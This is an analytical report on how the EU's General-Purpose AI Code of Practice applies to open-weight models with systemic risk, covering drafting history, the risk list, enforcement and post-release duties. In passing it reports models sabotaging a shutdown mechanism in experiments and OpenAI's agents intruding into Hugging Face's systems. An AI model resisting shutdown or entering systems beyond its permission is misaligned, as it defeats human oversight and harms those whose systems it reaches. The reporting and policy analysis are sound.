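# Open-weight models with systemic risk under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

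## Which open models are covered, and how the Code was written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that AI companies can use to show that they comply with part of the European Union's AI Act. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. It puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. It adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones on the market. Of the Code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

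A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and cut off those who abuse it, but a company that publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download can't do either for copies on other people's machines. The Act still puts the same core duties on both companies once a model carries systemic risk, so the people who wrote the Code had to work out what those duties could mean for a model that the public already has.

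### Open weights and open licences

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. With the weights and suitable hardware, a user can run the model without its developer's involvement, or train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights are publicly available for download, whatever their licence.

The Act's own category is narrower. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, draws three conditions from Article 53(2) and the Commission's guidelines. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution. The provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and usage. The provider must also not charge for the model or make money from it in other ways, such as tying it to paid support, showing advertisements on the download platform or collecting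 users' personal data. Common software licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT probably qualify. Licences that allow only research or ban commercial use do not, although the guidelines allow some proportionate restrictions aimed at safety.

An open-weight model may or may not count as free and open-source. The guide classifies OLMo 2 as free and open-source, but not Llama 3-8B, even though Meta also published its weights.

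### From Article 51 to Article 55

The rules apply only once a developer has placed the model on the EU market. Publishing weights can be enough, because the Act's recitals list direct download as a way of placing a model on the market, and free supply counts if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The rules apply wherever the developer is based, including China and the United States. The Act excludes models built solely for scientific research. It probably excludes hobbyists too, but the Hugging Face guide says nobody yet knows exactly where commercial activity begins.

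Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models ("high-impact capabilities"), or if the Commission designates it as equivalent on criteria such as size, benchmark results and number of users in the EU. Because capabilities are hard to compare, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

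A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the 10^25 threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data comes to about 6.3 × 10^24, which is under it. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count, so a model with a trillion parameters may also stay below the threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model based on its capabilities.

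A provider must notify the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the provider may then argue that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", and that Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the thresholds when technology or industry practice makes this necessary.

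Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but the exemption ends once a model is classified as having systemic risk.

| Duty | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Free and open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office, Article 53(1)(a) | Exempt | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Exempt | Applies |
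| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training data, Article 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
| EU representative for a provider from outside the EU, Article 54 | Exempt | Applies |
| Systemic-risk duties, Article 55(1) | Do not arise | Apply |

The last row is the heaviest. Under Article 55(1) a provider must:

- (a) evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
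- (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that may come from its development, release or use;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- (d) give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

Nothing in that list depends on how the provider distributes the model. A code of practice is guidance on meeting the Act's duties, so its drafters could decide what a good evaluation or adequate security looks like for a model with public weights, but they could not remove a duty. The Code was not meant to add duties either. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes its stated purpose of helping providers with their obligations under the Act "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". Only the EU's legislators could exempt open-weight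 models with systemic risk from Article 55 altogether.

In August 2025, the Hugging Face guide identified no model that had both systemic risk and a free and open-source licence. However, it placed Mistral Large 2 above the compute threshold, and the French company Mistral AI had published that model's weights under a research licence. There were therefore few open-weight models with systemic risk when the Code came out, but at least one. The licence no longer matters for these models under Article 53(2), but it matters a great deal that their weights are public.

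### Four working groups, three drafts

The AI Office ran a public consultation that closed in September 2024 and received 427 submissions. It chose thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, who began work in October in four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups dealt only with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake the group on governance.

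The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) appeared in November 2024, with comments due by the 28th. The chairs called it light in detail and filled some of the gaps with open questions. In the drafting principles, they wrote that measures might be "more or less specific and stringent" for some distribution strategies than for others, and gave open-sourcing as the example. They did not specify whether publishing weights would bring a provider lighter or heavier duties.

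A survey on this draft drew 354 responses. The chairs published the next version on 19 December 2024 and asked for comments by 15 January, a period that included the Christmas holidays. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) gives the principle a clearer direction: commitments may need adapting to the different tools that providers have for assessing and mitigating risk where "model weights are freely released". The focus had shifted from how strict to be towards what such providers can do. This was still only a principle, and the chairs warned that they had had little time to consider the responses and that significant changes were likely before the third draft.

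In the same document, the chairs assumed that there would be only a small number of models with systemic risk and a small number of providers, and much of the Code's structure rests on that assumption. If it proved wrong, they wrote, later drafts might need significant changes, such as a tiered system that kept most of the commitments for the models with the largest or most severe risks. They added that a company that modifies someone else's model should answer only for its modification. The assumption about numbers matters particularly for open-weight developers because it shaped how demanding the commitments are. A text written with a handful of very large companies in mind can require staff, outside evaluators and documentation that a smaller laboratory would struggle to supply. The drafting principles did promise to reflect differences in the size and capacity of providers, "where appropriate".

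The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, with comments open until 30 March. It had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, down from 19 in the second draft, plus two on transparency and copyright. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that around 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of the member states, took part in the working groups and provider workshops. The chairs held separate workshops with model providers throughout, and planned extra ones in the final round for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

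The drafters missed the Act's deadline at the start of May 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, just over three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. By then the Commission was describing as fact what had been an assumption, that few providers would be covered. Its announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, calls the Safety and Security chapter relevant only to "a limited number of providers of the most advanced models".

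### What a signature changes, and who gave one

Signing the Code changes how a provider proves that it meets its legal duties, but not the duties themselves. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for this purpose, so a signatory can point to its adherence. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods of proof would give. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. However, the preambles to the first two drafts stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the same four duties under Article 55.

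The Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

Mistral AI, a European company that has published the weights of a model above the threshold, is the most relevant signatory here. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, did not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the refusal in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. Neither objection is specific to open weights. The second conflicts with the Code's own statement that it extends no obligation, but that statement does not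 settle the matter, because a text can disclaim new duties and still describe existing ones in more demanding terms than a provider thinks the Act supports. Meta later signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the leading Chinese publishers of open weights, are not on the list of signatories. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary by Zhang Ying, gives the fullest explanation, though it concerns the labelling code, which the Chinese model developers also did not sign. It argues that a company that signs to win European customers may provoke Chinese restrictions on sending frontier weights abroad, while one that holds back faces higher compliance costs in Europe and loses its say over the rules. The reasoning would apply at least as well to the Safety and Security chapter, which requires far more disclosure than a labelling code,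 but it is Zhang's interpretation, not the companies' own account. Chinese models are still being used in Europe, and the same article reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel providers to act, after a first year in which it could only talk to them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists its powers: the Office may demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), call for corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). In serious cases the corrective measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The law firm WSGR puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

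The Office has used the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, declined to name the recipients. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor use after release. The questions about theft and monitoring fit a provider that has given its weights away much less well than one that still holds its model. Meta and Mistral were among the companies that did not immediately reply when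 Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

The Commission's tone has since hardened. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had caused a series of security incidents, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise this possibility in connection with specific incidents. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. Neither company releases the weights of its leading models, and no open-weight provider has been publicly identified as the target of a formal step.

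The EU's known actions on open-weight providers stop short of enforcement. According to an internal document seen by the news service MLex, the AI Office is closely monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors. The EU is also testing Chinese open-weight models, but *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity work meant to learn what the models can do.

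Limited capacity may explain part of the gap. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have given it other urgent work. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and two other civil-society groups ask for the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also ask for the means to check what providers report about themselves, since the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations.

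Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024.

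## Which risks open developers must assess

Article 55 obliges providers to assess systemic risks but does not list them. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the value chain. The impact may come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chairs of the Code had to turn this definition into a list that a company could work through.

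Each risk on the list costs a small developer money to assess. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a signatory to take every specified risk through the same steps before release. The signatory must write scenarios of how the harm could occur, gather outside evidence, test the model, carry out risk modelling, estimate the risk, and decide whether it is acceptable. The testers need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field, and the chairs consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests. Independent outsiders must normally test the model too, unless it closely resembles one already accepted as safe.

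### From six risks to four

The chairs started with six risks in November 2024. A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reduced them to five by merging automated AI research into a category called "loss of human oversight". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) restored that category's earlier name and moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration", leaving the four risks that also appear in the final text.

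| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
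| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional list | Example to draw upon |
| Privacy infringements | Signatories may add | Signatories must consider | Optional list | Example to draw upon |

The definitions also changed. Manipulation originally included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the "oversimplification of knowledge". The final text limits it to the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Loss of control first meant "issues related to the inability to control" powerful autonomous models. It now means that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is much easier to test for.

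A less visible change in March 2025 affects open developers more directly. The chairs deleted two of the criteria that the second draft had given for selecting risks. One was that assessment methods "exist or can reasonably be developed" and that a provider could meaningfully apply them. The other was that somebody had already shown that aspects of the risk could be assessed. The chairs explained that such practical considerations may change and may depend on the individual signatory. A developer who thought that a listed risk was not yet assessable could no longer cite the drafters' criteria.

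Signatories must assess at least the four specified risks. They must also list other risks that could be systemic and examine the nature and sources of those risks. The chairs count the way a provider releases its model as one such source. Signatories must then assess the listed risks that turn out to be systemic.

### Hugging Face's case against the list

Hugging Face, which took part in the drafting, made the most detailed case against the list from the open-source side. Its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), cover all six risks. Hugging Face considered CBRN risks remote, citing recent research. It argued that persuasion depends too much on context to be usefully evaluated at the model level, that loss of control has neither a clear definition nor an account of how the harm would happen, and that automated AI research at most makes other risks worse. It objected least to cyber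 offence and discrimination because they rest on specific models of harm, but it still doubted how well they related to anything measurable in a model outside a particular deployment.

The argument about small developers follows from this. Small laboratories can share the work and use open tools when researchers agree on what the danger is and how to test for it. Without that agreement, each company has to devise its own tests, which large companies have the staff to do. Hugging Face also suspected that large companies had shaped the list, since several had already published safety frameworks on the same topics and so would readily agree to those topics.

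It thought companies deploying immature systems in critical places were the most likely source of large-scale harm, and that the chairs had missed this. It compared the risk to the global computer outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update, and gave the example of AI-generated code failing in essential services. It wanted independent researchers to study such risks, using information from developers about their design choices, and suggested that the AI Office's scientific panel could coordinate the researchers.

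By March 2025 Hugging Face had dropped its doubts about measuring cyber offence. Its *EU AI Act* (2025), written within days of the Code's third draft, calls cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four risks and says that collaboration can make the cost of assessing it manageable. It says the other three present open developers with "an impossible challenge". On biology, it quotes a study that found no immediate risk from current models. On manipulation, it finds no convincing evidence that better models played a major part in misinformation on platforms, and it objects that developers could decide for themselves what counts as "harmful" or as "manipulation". It describes loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

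It concluded from this that nobody could prove due diligence on these three risks by citing an established scientific consensus. Large companies could produce loosely related results, but small ones that depended on shared, scientifically grounded methods could not. It considered the third draft worse in this respect because it discouraged companies from sharing evaluations, while the second had encouraged large companies to share them.

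The argument is strong on cost, but its standard of proof is high. The Code calls for rigorous, reproducible evaluations that match the state of the art, but it doesn't require consensus. A small laboratory can meet that standard with other people's methods if they are published. The final recitals again recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, though they don't oblige anyone to do it.

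As a fallback, Hugging Face suggested that the chairs move the three disputed risks to the optional list, at least until the review planned for two years later. Under this proposal, larger developers with particular concerns could continue their research. Since discrimination had already moved to that list, cyber offence would have been the only mandatory risk left. The change would have applied to all providers, not only those releasing open-weight models. The chairs did not adopt it.

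### Rights groups wanted a different list

Civil society groups shared some of these doubts but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. CDT Europe (2024), a Brussels organisation that works on human rights in technology policy, complained that the first draft put speculative dangers ahead of harms already happening. It was harsher than Hugging Face on cyber offence, seeing little evidence that current models added much to the risk from existing technology. It also worried that assessing vague risks would use up the limited resources of small companies and collaborative open-source projects. But it proposed broadening the discrimination category and adding privacy, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

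The third draft therefore disappointed both sides. The chairs kept the three risks that Hugging Face considered unassessable and demoted one of the two it considered better grounded. They reasoned that the list should contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, dealt better with the rest.

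CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes both claims. It argues that discrimination can grow with capability, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. It also argues that the other laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act covers only designated gatekeepers. Most of the AI Act's own rights protections apply to finished AI systems, whose makers may be unable to fix a fault in the underlying model. This last point applies especially to open-weight models, because the companies that build on them may have no contract with the developer.

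According to CDT, demotion also meant that providers did not have to define a level of unacceptable risk for the optional risks, though they still had to for each mandatory one. Nor did outside assessors have to check whether a provider had left something out.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) also objected, calling the optional status of rights risks "unacceptable". *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, made the risk list one of its two main complaints. The chairs made a partial concession in the final text. Discrimination, privacy and abusive imagery are now examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their own lists, whereas the third draft offered them for potential consideration. A signatory can still leave them out if it concludes that they are not specific to high-impact capabilities.

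### What the drafters answered

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote two FAQs and an explainer to answer stakeholders' questions. An unofficial website, *Code of Practice* (2025), publishes these alongside the Code's text. In response to the worry about small developers, the chairs and vice-chairs said they expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies at any time, and described it as friendly to newcomers.

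Hugging Face did not believe the estimate, because it saw small, focused teams reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on openly released work. In *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe welcomed the estimate but asked the AI Office to reconsider the duties if the estimate proved wrong. The institute, a Munich non-profit that helps small companies adopt AI, also doubted that the chapter was friendly to newcomers, since compliance would still take significant money and staff.

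By July 2025 the chairs were worried about how many models the rules could cover. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they repeated that they had drafted for 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider thresholds based on capabilities and give providers a quick way to contest their classification.

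These changes would help a company whose large model lags well behind the best, but would do little for the developers Hugging Face had in mind, small teams that build frontier models. Under Article 51, a frontier model carries systemic risk because of its capabilities, and a threshold based on capabilities would identify it more reliably than the current one.

The chairs address the lack of scientific consensus in the recitals. Both the second draft and the final text invoke the precautionary principle, especially where the science is too limited or too weak to assess a risk fully. Signatories should also extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks. Hugging Face saw missing evidence as a reason to make a risk optional, whereas the chairs treat it as a reason for caution. That is a reasonable basis for listing a risk, but it does not help a developer decide what to do when the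 available tests are inconclusive.

Small firms got some relief, but less than the early drafts suggested. The first two drafts promised "simplified ways of compliance" where appropriate, but also said detailed assessment was particularly important where a provider lacked relevant expertise. Read literally, that could have required more of an inexperienced laboratory than of Google. The final recitals omit the remark about expertise. They say simplified compliance, such as exemption from some reporting commitments, "should be possible as proportionate" for small and medium-sized enterprises and for somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. These firms may also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations, and the Office "may provide" it.

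None of this removes a risk from the list. Hugging Face had complained that the third draft mostly tied proportionality to the risk and seldom to the developer. The final text still puts the risk first, with one recital that makes the depth of assessment depend on the risk and a separate one that allows for the developer's size. The third draft defined a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover under €50 million or a balance sheet under €43 million, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could qualify. ACT | The App Association, which represents small software companies, still thought the third draft sidelined them in practice.

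Safety groups defended the result. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of the French non-profit SaferAI described the chapter's list of dangerous capabilities and tendencies as close to the state of the art, and treated the four risks as non-negotiable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expects the chapter to push the leading developers towards measurably safer practices. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that developers should release open weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. That would put the burden of proof on developers, and Hugging Face thought small developers could not meet it.

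### The disputed risks in 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face argued that three of the risks were remote and that a small developer could not assess them. Evidence since then supports the second claim more than the first.

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) tested AI models and expert virologists on practical laboratory questions. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 percent right, while the experts averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to suit their own specialisms. It is less clear whether this knowledge helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the core laboratory work, against 6.6 percent of those with just the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual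 tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

A small developer can cheaply run a set of questions that somebody else has written, but it can't run a laboratory trial for every model. Even Anthropic, which has far more resources, did not get a clear answer about Claude Opus 4. It put stricter safeguards on the model in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Such safeguards work only if the developer keeps the model's weights private.

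AI's ability to persuade, which underlies the risk of manipulation, is now hard to dispute. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was better than champion debaters at changing minds and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. But hidden persuasion had little effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' position on an economic policy whenever the subject arose. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

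This fits Hugging Face's December 2024 argument that persuasion depends on context. It also raises doubts about the final text's particular emphasis on influence that people cannot detect, since that kind barely worked in this experiment. The experiment covered only one policy question, which is little to generalise from, and it measured persuasion rather than harmful manipulation. Even so, it took 3,160 participants and two months, so a developer would struggle to get comparable evidence about its own model before release.

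Hugging Face and the chairs had no dispute over cyber offence by 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models intruded into Hugging Face's systems, which makes the doubts CDT Europe raised about this risk in 2024 look dated. The incident shows that developers of capable models have to take the risk seriously however they release them. It is not evidence that open weights are more dangerous, because the models belonged to a closed provider.

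The intrusion also bears on loss of control. The final text's definition includes failing to direct a model reliably, and OpenAI had no reason to want its models inside another company's systems. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter et al., 2025) had already found in experiments that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when explicitly told not to interfere. An artificial test and one intrusion are far from a catastrophe, but it is no longer fair to call loss of control "science fiction".

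A small laboratory can run experiments like the shutdown test, but it is hard to know what a good result proves. The Code requires evaluators to match the skill of the people who might misuse a model, and to check whether safeguards survive attacks such as further training. Open-weight developers therefore have to account for anyone who might download the model, and for whatever tools and training data they add.

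## Duties after the weights are public

An open-weight developer can test its model as thoroughly as any other company before release, but afterwards it cannot monitor users, cut them off, or stop people from training the model further. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio also chaired, notes that the developer also cannot roll back every copy or ensure that each one gets a safety update. Much of the Safety and Security chapter concerns the period after release, so the chairs had to decide what to ask of a provider that has given up most of its control.

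### What the drafts asked for

In the November 2024 *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs mostly asked for suggestions on what providers should do after releasing open weights. Sub-Measure 11.4 would have required every signatory to monitor its model after release, using methods that depended on how the provider distributed it. For open weights, it suggested checking whether users kept to the licence, looking for evidence of real-world use, and studying scientific analyses of the model. The chairs asked what methods could let providers monitor released weights "without major side effects for the downstream users", which incident-response processes would suit open-weight providers, and how such providers could test a model as part of products that other companies build. Other parts of the draft assumed that providers would keep control of their models. Sub-Measure 14.1,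 for example, called for companies to say when they would remove a model from deployment or delete it.

A month later, some measures in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed its principle that providers who release weights have different tools. Signatories needed a process for taking a model out of service only if the model was "not openly released", and the draft encouraged only closed providers to log how people used their models.

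Open providers had further duties under other measures. Under Measure 6.5, a company could stop assessing a model once it had retired it, but open-source providers had to keep monitoring theirs. This makes some sense, since people keep using an open model after its developer retires it, but the duty had no end date. Under Measure 10.5, providers that only released their models openly were to enforce their licences so that licensees would evaluate the model inside a realistic product. Where other monitoring failed, signatories were also to enforce licences that required users to share evidence of systemic risks (Measure 10.12). A provisional target was for half of all licensees to report useful evidence on the highest tier of risk.

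A company with twenty business customers could try using its licence to require them to test and report, but a company whose model has a million downloads doesn't know who its licensees are. Such a licence would also be hard to reconcile with free and open-source terms.

The chairs withdrew most of this in March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed the requirement to monitor models after retirement because it "seemed hard to implement especially for open-weights models". The draft made licensing one option among several, and asked providers that lacked information to use their best efforts to get it from the companies building on their models. It no longer required signatories to define incident responses in advance.

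One change, by contrast, removed the exception for openly released models from the passage on taking a model out of service. Signatories now had to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risk was unacceptable, or "otherwise address" the risk. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues also dropped the "otherwise address" option but kept the words "as necessary".

### One model, released in two ways

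Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into well-defended networks with little human help, but safety training makes it refuse requests to do so. The company could offer the model through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the company's servers, or it could publish the weights. The same measures in the Code's final text apply in both cases, but with different results.

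| Duty | Through an API | As downloadable weights | Effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the risk (4.1, 4.2) | Can rely on safeguards that the company controls | Must allow for copies without those safeguards | Moves to before release; could rule it out |
| Withdrawal and recall (4.2) | Company switches the model off | Company stops its own distribution, but copies remain | Weakens |
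| Safety mitigations (5.1) | Company can add or update them at any time | Must be in the weights and survive further training | Moves to before release; could rule it out |
| Staged access (5.1) | Company can widen or narrow access | Possible only until publication | Moves to before release |
| Monitoring (3.5) | Usage logs and public sources | Public sources and other people's reports | Weakens |
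| Incident reports (9.3) | Fixed deadlines, with logs as evidence | Same deadlines, with evidence in other hands | Weakens in content |

The company first has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It writes the criteria itself, but for the four specified risks these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do. It must also leave a safety margin for mitigations that people might circumvent or deactivate. For the API version, the company can argue that refusals, filters and account checks keep the dangerous ability out of reach, and it can tighten them if that proves wrong. This argument is much weaker for the open version, because filters are separate software that a downloader can leave out, and further training can undo refusals. A realistic assessment therefore has to consider the model without refusals or filters.

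If that stripped model fails the company's own criteria for acceptable risk, Measure 4.2 requires the company not to release it until further mitigations have made the risk acceptable. The chapter does not prohibit publishing weights, but in this case it would prevent the company from doing so, while still allowing it to release the API version. A company with more lenient criteria might find the same model acceptable, although it would have to justify those criteria to the AI Office.

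Measure 4.2 also applies if the risk becomes unacceptable later. The AI Act defines withdrawal as a measure to stop further supply, and recall as one to get a product back or disable it, though it defines both for AI systems rather than models. A provider can shut down an API within minutes. If it has released the weights, it can withdraw the model by deleting the files and asking hosting sites to do the same, but it can do little to recall downloaded copies beyond asking people to delete them. Measure 4.2 also mentions changing the licence, but this would not affect copies already released under Apache 2.0, which is irrevocable.

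Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and to suit the provider's release strategy. It gives fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to misbehave, as an example of such pressure. The lists of safety mitigations in the second and third drafts did not mention these attacks, so the final text is stricter on the point that matters most for open weights. Of the mitigations it gives as examples, monitoring inputs and outputs is useless for a copy on someone else's computer. Filtering the training data is more promising, because a downloader cannot reactivate something the model never learned.

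The Code also lists staged access as an example of a mitigation, including "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The third draft had asked signatories to use their best efforts to stage access where necessary, but the final text lets them choose between this and other mitigations. The company in the example could run the API for six months, study the logs and then decide whether to publish the weights. It would learn more about what people attempt with the guarded model than about what they could do after retraining it.

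### Monitoring and incident reports

Measure 3.5 lists eleven examples of monitoring methods. Signatories must take them into account but need not adopt them all. Eight work about as well for downloaded weights as for an API: user feedback, reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties, community evaluations, talks with affected groups, support for research, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. Logging does not work when the model runs on other people's machines. Collecting information about breaches of use restrictions depends on someone noticing them. The remaining example, monitoring reasoning that the provider hides from users, is expressly for models whose weights are not public.

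This partly answers the chairs' question of November 2024. An open-weight provider can learn a good deal about public use, but all eight methods depend on people coming forward or leaving traces, and a careful criminal does neither. If the provider also runs its own chatbot on the model, it must monitor the model there, but that monitoring covers only its own customers.

Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. They may provide this access by publishing weights. A company that publishes only the safety-trained version must still arrange access to the less restricted one, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

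A provider must include what it learns in its Model Report. The final text requires updates every six months for a signatory's most capable models, restoring a rule that the third draft had dropped. Among the exceptions are models whose abilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. A published file stays the same, but other people retrain copies of it and connect them to new tools. Measure 7.6 lists further training and additional tools as reasons for an update but does not specify whether changes made by others count. They probably do, because signatories must interpret the chapter in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

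Incidents show the difference most clearly. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must send a first report to the AI Office within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights obligations.

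The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it. Suppose that eight months after release, criminals use the example model to shut down a regional power grid. If they used the API, the company may find their account in its logs, suspend it and send the AI Office the relevant requests. If they used the open weights, the company may first hear of its model's role from the police or a newspaper, and it has the same two days from then to report.

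The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. If some of this information is missing, the company reports what it knows and records the gaps. It must then provide a root cause analysis that includes the inputs the attackers used, which may exist only on the attackers' machines. Updates are due every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. The chapter doesn't define when an incident counts as resolved if the attackers still have the model.

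The final text makes it somewhat more likely that the provider of an open-weight model will hear of an incident. The third draft listed reviewing press reports, social media, research papers and incident databases as one example of a suitable method, but the final text requires it. It also requires signatories to tell users and people who modify the model how to report an incident. These steps cost little, and they are by far the most useful for a company without usage logs.

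### Whether safeguards survive modification

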